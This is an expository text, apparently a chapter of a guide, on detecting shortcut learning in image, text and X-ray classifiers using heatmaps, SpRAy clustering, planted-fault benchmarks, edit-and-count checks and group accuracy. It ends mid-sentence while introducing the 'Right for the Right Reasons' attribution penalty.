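An engineer who doesn't yet suspect a fault has to decide which heatmaps to look at. The model's mistakes are a good place to start, because they include inputs where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the husky and wolf experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, the two misclassified animals were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow, and a random sample of ten pictures might have included neither.

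Examining a model's mistakes isn't enough to find a shortcut, since a shortcut mostly produces correct answers on the test set. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. They were about equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

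The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest in the bottom left corner, over a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tag. When the team erased it from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. An engineer who had looked only at misclassified horses would probably have seen few tags, so the sample should also include confident, correct predictions.

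The sample should also include every class and every source of data. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier from 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 535 from a public collection on GitHub. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. A sample drawn in proportion to the data would consist mostly of NIH images, on which the classifier made no errors.

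The engineer searches the sample for bright regions outside the object, regions that recur in the same place, and negative scores on the object itself. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "boat" had all three. Water along the bottom of the picture scored positive, and boats that blocked the view of the water scored negative.

Two summaries make such patterns easier to see. One is the average heatmap for a class, which for the Fisher vector classifier's horses was bright along the bottom and in the tagged corner. The other, for datasets that have a box drawn around each object, is a ratio:

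μ = (average positive score per pixel outside the box) / (average positive score per pixel inside it)

A high μ means the model relies heavily on the surroundings. A low μ is weaker evidence that the model has no fault, because a model that relies mainly on the object can still use a shortcut a little.

### Why a few heatmaps prove little

If a shortcut appears in a fraction p of the images, a random sample of n images contains no examples of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

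| Share of images with the shortcut | Chance that ten images all lack it | Images needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the horse tag) | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

These figures are for seeing the shortcut once, when a single bright corner is easy to dismiss as noise. Joseph Janizek, who worked on a study of COVID-19 classifiers described below, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a handful of X-rays can make a system appear to work properly: "Problems only become clear once you look at many images."

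For text and tables, an engineer can stretch a small budget by choosing the examples well. The selection algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues starts from a table W, in which Wᵢⱼ is the score of feature j in example i. It gives each feature an overall importance

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

and then repeatedly adds the example that brings in the most importance not yet covered. Suppose "Posting" has a score of 1 in three documents, "Host" has a score of 1 in two of those three, and "God" has a score of 1 in a fourth document. The importances are 1.73, 1.41 and 1. The algorithm first takes a document with both "Posting" and "Host", which covers 3.15. The other "Posting" documents would now add nothing, so it takes the one with "God". This greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

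Ribeiro and colleagues tested the algorithm for choosing examples on crowd workers, who had to pick the better of two text classifiers, one of which relied on message headers. Each condition had 100 workers, and each worker saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per classifier. Workers picked the better classifier more often when the documents were chosen by the algorithm than by random selection. The algorithm favours features that matter in many examples, so it can miss a rare shortcut when it selects only a few examples. It also needs features that mean the same thing across examples. Words meet this requirement, but a patch of one photograph has no counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to choose images.

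### Spectral Relevance Analysis

For images, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can inspect a few from each. It works on one class at a time.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.
2. Shrink every heatmap to the same small grid, 20 by 20 in their experiments, by adding up the scores within each cell.
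3. Link each heatmap to the k others most similar to it, with k = log(n) for n images. Set wᵢⱼ = 1 if either heatmap is among the other's k nearest, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute L = D − W, where W is the table of links and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. Find the smallest eigenvalues of L and their eigenvectors.
5. Look for the first large jump between successive eigenvalues, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the suggested number of clusters. Assign heatmaps to clusters with an ordinary clustering method, using their entries in those eigenvectors.
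6. Inspect images and heatmaps from each cluster, and work out what they share.

Step 4 works because, for any list of values v with one value per heatmap,

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over linked pairs. The result is small when linked heatmaps have similar values, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are nearly constant within a tightly linked group and change between groups.

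Take four heatmaps, A and B bright in the corner, C and D bright in the centre, with links only between A and B and between C and D. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two clusters. Now add a weak link of 0.1 between B and C. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, so the jump survives. The second eigenvector is roughly (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), and its signs separate the corner pair from the centre pair. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which lets an engineer compare classes of different sizes.)

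SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four clusters: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and show-jumping hurdles. Clustering the photographs or the neural network's heatmaps did not produce this separation. The tag was therefore a pattern in how one model used the pictures, and an engineer sorting them by eye or by similarity would probably not have found it.

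The team already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known fault. The aeroplane result is better evidence that it can find an unknown one. The network needed square inputs, and the team had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy put the affected images in a small separate cluster, and when the team made the images square in other ways, the aeroplane score fell. The network's μ for aeroplanes was low, so this ratio would not have exposed the fault.

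Several choices affect what SpRAy finds:

- **The attribution method.** SpRAy inherits its defects. Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly depend on the model, so clustering them would probably just sort the pictures by their outlines.
- **Position.** Two shrunken heatmaps are similar if they are bright in the same cells. That suits a tag that always sits in one corner, though even there SpRAy split one shortcut into two clusters according to the shape of the picture. A watermark that moves around may not form a cluster at all.
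- **The number of neighbours.** If k is 5 and only three images contain the shortcut, each of them must link to at least three images without it, which blurs the cluster. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles when a group is very small or the features are complex.
- **The eigengap.** The Fisher vector classifier also used plain sky as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues.

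The size of the grid mattered less, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results. Step 6 still takes judgement, because SpRAy doesn't show which clusters are faults, and valid strategies such as detecting a horse and rider also form clusters.

### Chest X-rays

In the COVID-19 study, the researchers first saw performance drop, then used heatmaps to help explain it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, imitated the way other teams had built their classifiers. They took their 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 from one US hospital and their 408 with it from a collection of published figures and web images, so a network could do well by recognizing an image's source.

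Their networks performed well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost about half of their predictive performance on images from a collection of 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost as much, and the loss was just as large when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the American set, even though both Spanish collections came from the same region.

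The heatmaps came from a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here the negative training images. They sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these suspicions by editing images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and only four of the random swaps raised them more. In the positive image, the log odds fell by 5.63, and no random swap lowered them further. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where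 they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the networks can respond strongly to a marker but not how often a marker determines the prediction.

A good result on external data would not have ruled out shortcuts either. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish sets, so a network could rely on position and still be accurate on both. Heatmaps can draw attention to such a shortcut even when it doesn't lower accuracy on the available data.

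### Models trained without labels

Many engineers now add a small classifier to a large model that someone else trained without class labels. Kauffmann and colleagues built their COVID-19 classifier this way, using PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their accompanying text. PubMedCLIP has no class score to explain, so their method, BiLRP, explains why the network represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 images, much of the similarity came from writing on the X-rays. The analysis didn't require the diagnosis or source of each image, so an engineer could run it before building any classifier.

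Kauffmann and colleagues found similar faults in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Its accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the logo was added to every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the truck itself, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. On a rebalanced set in which every picture contained a person, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and BarlowTwins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. These losses are moderate, but every classifier built on the same model can inherit the fault.

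### What a heatmap can't show

A heatmap is a poor tool for finding a fault that has no location, as with the sepia photographs that LIME can't explain. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product photograph with photographs of sound products. Its pixel heatmaps looked mostly reasonable, with the highest scores on the defect and some unexplained scores in the background. The team then computed scores for spatial frequencies as well as pixels, and found that most of the background contribution came from very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

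Sharpness and contrast are similar. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for them in the data instead, using "shortcut detectives", models that each test for one such property. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The paper found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public X-ray dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The engineer still has to check whether a particular model uses an available shortcut.

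*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds colour profile, size, position and the absence of a feature to the list of things that attributions can miss. Heatmaps can sometimes reveal that a classifier relies on an absence. The Fisher vector classifier treated a lack of structure in the sky as evidence for an aeroplane, and its signed heatmaps gave negative scores to trees and other objects that interrupted the sky. But when the missing feature leaves no trace in the picture, there is nothing to highlight. If a classifier labels people "doctor" because they aren't wearing a nurse's cap, the heatmap may just highlight hair.

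A bright patch over a person's hair could mean that the model uses their sex, age, hairstyle or hair colour, and the heatmap looks the same in each case.

A highlighted feature also isn't necessarily a shortcut. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, ran a planted-fault test on a classifier of emotions in speech. They added coughs to the "happy" recordings only, and the area under the ROC curve for "happy" (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Their explanations located the coughs well, with an average score of 0.92 on the same scale. But in the example they show, a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, probably because coughs were rare in its training data. An engineer who saw only that explanation might have looked for a cough shortcut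 that didn't exist.

### How engineers misread the tools

Specialists in explanation methods carried out the searches above. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied more ordinary users. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then watched 11 others work with a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census and a model trained on it. Five had SHAP, and the other six had a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and is simple enough to read directly. Everyone received a tutorial, and the researchers asked questions that led towards each problem.

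| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours cut into four uneven bands | 3 of 11 |
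| Data out of date | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to debug from | A request for improvements, based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants did best on the last two, where the question more or less raised the issue. On the four problems hidden in the data, most participants missed the fault even when they had a plot of the affected feature. The numbers are small and combine both tools, and no group worked without a tool, so we can't tell whether the plots helped or hurt.

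Participants misused the tools in fairly consistent ways, though. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available and produced plots, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found a bias towards deploying the model, even among people who had noticed something suspicious. The bias persisted when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, but more experienced data scientists were less prone to it.

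The redundant education columns show how a correct plot can lead to a wrong conclusion. If a model uses both columns, SHAP splits the credit between them, and each looks less important than education is. For the same reason, an engineer checking whether a model relies on a sensitive attribute could wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Adding up the scores of related columns before ranking them avoids the worst of these errors.

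### Writing the suspicion down

A note such as "the model looks at the corner" is hard to test because almost any later result fits it. A useful note specifies the feature, the class and the images, and includes a prediction of how a specific change will affect the output. It also includes a comparison, since covering any part of an image can alter the output.

| What the heatmaps highlight | Claim to test | Comparison |
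|---|---|---|
| Bottom left corner of horse pictures | Erasing the tag lowers the "horse" score, and pasting it onto cars raises it | Erase or paste a patch of the same size elsewhere |
| Side markers on X-rays | Swapping markers between positive and negative images moves both scores towards the other class | Swap random patches of the same size |
| Top and bottom edges of aeroplane pictures | Squaring the picture by another method lowers the "aeroplane" score | Do the same to pictures that were already nearly square |
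| Faces and hair of nurses | Changing apparent sex, with the clothes and room left alone, changes the label | Change the hairstyle but not the apparent sex |

The comparison in the last row separates two concepts that share the same pixels, which inspecting more heatmaps would not do. The engineer should also record how many heatmaps they inspected and how many showed the pattern, including for classes where it didn't appear. Finding a bright corner in three of 12 tagged pictures calls for a different amount of work than finding one in three of 300. Controlled experiments have also found that heatmaps can highlight a feature the model doesn't use.

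## Checking a suspected fault before repairing it

A highlighted feature is evidence of a fault only if heatmaps highlight that feature more often for models that rely on it than for models that don't. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag at 10%. If heatmaps highlight the tag for 90% of models that rely on it and 20% of models that don't, seeing it highlighted raises the chance to 33%. If the second figure is 80% instead of 20%, the chance rises only to 11%. Planted-fault tests help show which case is closer to the truth, because researchers know what each model relies on.

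### Four kinds of planted bug

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and compared heatmaps from up to 15 attribution methods.

| Bug | How the team planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Background shortcut | Pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest | Most methods gave the background substantial scores |
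| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | A mislabelled picture's heatmap looked much as it did for a network trained on the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Reset weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output | Guided Backprop and several related methods barely responded to the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects | Heatmaps often looked normal, although the ranking of the pixels was usually quite different |

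The background result is the most encouraging of the four, but it depends on which mask the team used for scoring. The network had learned the shortcut, since it sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with a strict mask that assigned all the attribution to the background, and the other two scored below 0.1. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a looser mask, which weighted the background by the method's own scores for the same scene without the animal. One method scored 0.98 on the looser mask and 0.075 on the strict one.

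Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also dispute the strict mask. They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it could classify both animals without backgrounds and backgrounds without animals. A heatmap that attributes part of the prediction to the dog may therefore be correct.

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures with the models' predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether each model was ready to sell. A sound model received median ratings of 4 with gradient heatmaps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. A model trained on random labels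 received 1, 2 and 1, respectively. Participants mainly cited wrong predictions as their reason for rejecting the random-label model and another model with a reset final layer.

For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. The heatmaps were probably the only useful clue to this fault, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures and most predictions would have been right. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. All the participants could judge a dog's breed to some extent, so it's unclear how they would have behaved with X-rays.

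### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

An engineer rarely knows in advance which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They attached each shortcut to one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

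In this study, the team also measured false alarms by giving the same tagged pictures to models that relied on the tag and to models that didn't, then comparing both sets of heatmaps with a mask of the tag. The ranges below cover the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.

| Task | Similarity to the tag, model relies on it | Similarity to the tag, model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
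| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The bone-age heatmaps separate the sound models from the faulty ones fairly well. The dog heatmaps hardly separate them, and the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the sound model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). Guided Backprop had the highest similarity in both columns for every task, as expected, since it mostly traces outlines. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) had also found that some methods are more prone to false positives than others.

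Blur was much harder to detect. Even when the model relied on it, the heatmaps' similarity to the blurred region was only 0.13 to 0.35, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak at best. An engineer looking at these heatmaps would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. It warned some of them beforehand that the model might rely on a shortcut. Among those who weren't warned, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. With the warning, the SmoothGrad median was still 3. Only people who had both the warning and a different tool, TCAV, rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept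 that the user names, such as "tag", so its users also need to suspect a concept before they can test it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to identify which kind of network had produced a single Integrated Gradients heatmap. On heatmaps from networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second dataset, it succeeded even when the pictures lacked the shortcut and came from classes unrelated to it.

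However, the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same planted shortcut, so the shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense. An engineer with one suspect model and no collection of faulty ones can't repeat the procedure. Still, the result shows that attribution scores can contain traces of a fault that a person doesn't see in a heatmap.

### Forcing the model to use the planted feature

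Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which only the planted feature helps the model predict the label. They took photographs of two bird species, gave each photograph a random label, and then altered only those labelled positive, by adding a watermark, blur or noise or by changing the brightness or hue. Because the labels are random, a network that ignores the alteration can't expect an accuracy above 50%. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability r, the limit is the larger of r and 1 − r.

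Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have relied almost entirely on the alteration. The team then measured what share of the attribution fell within the altered region R:

share = Σᵢ∈R |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Pixels in the region therefore received, on average, about 3.3 times as much attribution as pixels outside it, which could look convincing on a heatmap. But 31% of the attribution fell on pixels that contained no information about the label.

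The methods also tended to highlight the watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can classify a picture as negative because it has no watermark, so Zhou and colleagues counted attribution to the corner where the watermark would have been as correct. Heatmaps often failed to highlight that corner, so they could mislead an engineer about why the network gave a negative answer.

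A similar test on text used beer reviews in which only the articles predicted the label, with "the" appearing in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, but its attention weights, which some people read as attributions, gave the articles only 8.6% of the total, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means training a model that is sure to use a known feature and checking that the chosen method highlights it. The dog-breed results above suggest also testing the method on a second model that doesn't use the feature, since a method that highlights the feature in both models can't show whether a model uses it.

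In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector. They planted triggers in a network trained on ImageNet, so that a small smiley-face patch, for instance, made it label almost any picture "bullfrog". The patches covered about 8% of the image, and each one worked at least 92% of the time. The team ran the methods on pictures containing a patch and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Most of the methods did little or no better than the edge detector.

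This test was easier than the engineer's task because the team supplied pictures that contained the trigger. The comparison covered only patch triggers, not the textures and everyday objects, such as forks, that the team also used as triggers.

### A watermark that may or may not matter

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether attribution to a watermark depends on what the model has learned about it. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

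At test time, they made two copies of every picture, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average attribution per pixel on the watermark by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average attribution. The last two columns below give this ratio for Integrated Gradients on pictures of dogs. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve.

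| Watermarks in training | AUROC, 80%/20% test set | AUROC, 50%/50% test set | AUROC, no watermarks | Ratio with watermark | Ratio without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.31 | 1.20 |
| Edge detector, no model | – | – | – | 1.58 | 1.05 |

The networks in the first row rely on the watermark, since their AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stops predicting the class. But their heatmaps highlight it only slightly more than those of the balanced networks, and less than those of networks trained without watermarks. The edge detector's ratio is close to that of the balanced networks.

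Clark and colleagues tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backprop. Depending on the method and the networks compared, whether the picture contained the watermark explained 42% to 72% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained at most 3%. When the comparison included networks trained without watermarks, training explained as much as 33%. But the watermark received the most attribution in those networks, which is the opposite of what would help find shortcuts.

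The team then reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and trained the networks again. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well. But adding the watermark now lowered the attribution on the watermark area with Gradient SHAP and one variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. It also lowered it with Integrated Gradients for the 80%/20% and balanced networks, but still raised it with Deconvolution and the other variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

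The baseline partly explains this reversal. Integrated Gradients usually uses a baseline of zero, so a bright watermark gets a low score under the reversed coding, just as a black one does under the normal coding. The experiment didn't try other baselines.

There are other reasons to draw a narrower conclusion from the study than that heatmaps ignore the model. The watermark may well have affected the networks that had never seen one, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the 80%/20% test set, so some of the attribution it received in their heatmaps could be faithful. The balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath, as with the suppressor variables described earlier. The experiment shows that heatmaps are poor at telling a shortcut from a feature that affects the output for some other reason, which is still a serious problem for anyone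 planning a repair.

The 3% figure also combines pictures with and without the watermark, even though training made little difference to the pictures without it. For Integrated Gradients on watermarked dogs alone, the published means and standard errors imply a share of roughly 12%. Even for these pictures, a picture would score higher with a network that relied on the watermark than with a balanced one only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

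Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of the attribution scores before averaging them, which discards the sign. A network that relies on the watermark should treat it as evidence for "dog", so signed scores might have separated the networks better. They also used only one type of small network, with default settings, and didn't test Grad-CAM, LIME or the plain gradient. However, the pattern was similar when the watermark's position varied. In a second experiment, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, attribution to lightness mostly followed how bright the picture was, whatever the network had learned about brightness.

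These tests suggest that a heatmap highlighting a bright, sharp-edged feature is weak evidence of a shortcut. A difference between two models' heatmaps of the same picture is better evidence, because the picture alone can't explain it. The heatmaps of the horse photographs differed in this way, but the main evidence that the copyright tag was a shortcut came when Lapuschkin and colleagues erased it and pasted it elsewhere.

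### Changing the feature and counting the outputs

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues includes a simple version of this check, which the team used to decide which models relied on a shortcut before testing any heatmaps. They took pictures that didn't contain the feature and that the model didn't assign to the suspected class. They added the feature to each one and calculated

spurious score = (pictures that switch to the suspected class) / (pictures edited)

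A model counted as relying on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three planted shortcuts. These cut-offs separated the two groups of models clearly, but they aren't a standard for deployment. A score of 0.4 would still be a serious fault in a medical model.

For a real model, the engineer can extend the check as follows:

1. Add the feature to pictures without it, and count how many switch to the suspected class.
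2. Remove it from pictures that have it, and count how many leave that class.
3. Swap it between classes where each has its own version, such as two hospitals' tags.
4. Make a comparison edit of the same size elsewhere in each picture, and count again.
5. Repeat with another way of editing, such as filling the gap from the surrounding pixels instead of with grey.

Suppose the model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to the older age groups. Adding the tag moves 176 of them to "pre-puberty", a score of 0.88, while adding a blank patch moves only four. The engineer can then be fairly confident that the model responds to the tag. If the blank patch also moved 150, the model would be responding to almost any patch, and the tag itself might not matter much.

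The engineer should record the change in the model's score as well as the label, because a feature can shift every score without changing many labels. A small test can also miss label changes. If none of 30 edited pictures changes label, the true rate of label changes could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of 300 does, the upper limit is about 1%.

Editing works best when the feature is easy to isolate. An engineer can paste a tag into an image in seconds, but changing a person's apparent age without changing anything else is difficult. Some properties that heatmaps miss are easy to edit, such as background blur and brightness, which each take one line of code to change.

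A changed output doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut. A network that has never seen a watermark may respond to one just because it is unfamiliar. The engineer also needs to count how often the feature appears with each class in the training data, and to measure accuracy on examples where that association doesn't hold.

### Accuracy by group and on outside data

The engineer divides the test set into groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, and computes the accuracy in each to see where the association fails. Average group accuracy weights every group equally, however few images it contains. Worst group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group.

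In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pictures, 98% of the dogs and 2% of the cats have a watermark. The table shows how many pictures three hypothetical models classify correctly.

| Group | Images | Reads only the watermark | Relies on it partly | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with watermark | 490 | 490 | 485 | 441 |
| Dog without | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Cat with watermark | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
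| Cat without | 490 | 490 | 485 | 441 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | 98% | 98.2% | 90% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | 50% | 79.5% | 90% |
| **Worst group accuracy** | | 0% | 60% | 90% |

The model that reads only the watermark gets 980 of the 1,000 pictures right without recognizing any animals. The model that relies partly on the watermark has nearly the same overall accuracy, and both score higher than the model that ignores it. Anyone choosing by overall accuracy would therefore reject the model that ignores the watermark, even though it is the only one that works equally well in all four groups.

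Ten images are too few to measure a model's accuracy on a group reliably. A model that gets nine of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The engineer can collect more images of cats with watermarks or paste a watermark onto cat images from the larger group. Pasting is easier, but it tests only the kind of watermark that the engineer thought to paste.

Editing test images can show which feature a model relies on. Clark and colleagues' balanced test set contained the same photographs as the 80%/20% test set with the watermarks redistributed, so only the watermarks could explain the drop in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79. Data from another hospital would change the scanners, the patients and perhaps the labelling at once, so a drop in performance would show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. If performance held steady, the model could still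 be relying on a shortcut that is also present in the new data, such as the patient's position in the COVID-19 X-rays.

Outside data are still worth testing, because they can contain problems that nobody has suspected. Edited pictures test the suspicion the engineer already has.

### From the cause to a remedy

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) sort bugs by whether they come from the training data, from the model's code and weights, or from the inputs it receives in use. This is a practical way to choose a repair, because retraining on better data won't fix a program that prepares images wrongly after deployment.

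| Confirmed cause | Evidence for it | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | Experts relabel a sample and often disagree with the originals | Correct the labels |
| A shortcut from the way people collected the data | Edits change the output, and accuracy is low where the association fails | Collect or rebalance data, or change the training |
| A processing artefact, such as repeated border pixels | Preparing the same pictures another way changes the output | Correct the preprocessing, and retrain if the training images contain the artefact |
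| Reset or damaged weights | Accuracy collapses even on ordinary test images | Reload the weights or correct the code |
| A feature that helps the model cancel noise | The feature alone doesn't predict the label, and accuracy is steady across groups | None needed |
| An association that will hold in use | It has a known cause that won't change after deployment | None needed, but keep checking |

Heatmaps are of little use for finding wrong labels. In a small trial, Adebayo and colleagues instead ranked the training examples by how strongly each one influenced the model's loss on that same example. For 50 mislabelled examples, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set rather than relabel all of it.

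A shortcut may also need no repair if the association behind it is stable. Clark and colleagues give the example of a gene that causes both a disease's symptoms and a visible change in medical scans. A model that diagnoses the disease from that change relies on a feature that doesn't cause the symptoms, but the association should hold in other hospitals because the biology should be the same. An association with a hospital's tag may not last, since the hospital can redesign the tag at any time.

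Although their heatmaps highlighted the watermark, the balanced cat and dog networks need no repair either, because they scored 0.89 on all three test sets.

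## Retraining with attribution penalties or corrected data

An engineer who has confirmed that a classifier relies on a shortcut can change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class. The team behind the doctor and nurse classifier did this by adding female doctors and male nurses. The engineer can instead keep the data and add an attribution penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty grows with the attribution on features that someone has marked as irrelevant.

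### The penalty on gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the penalty that much later work builds on. A person supplies a mask A, in which Aₙᵢ is 1 if feature i is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

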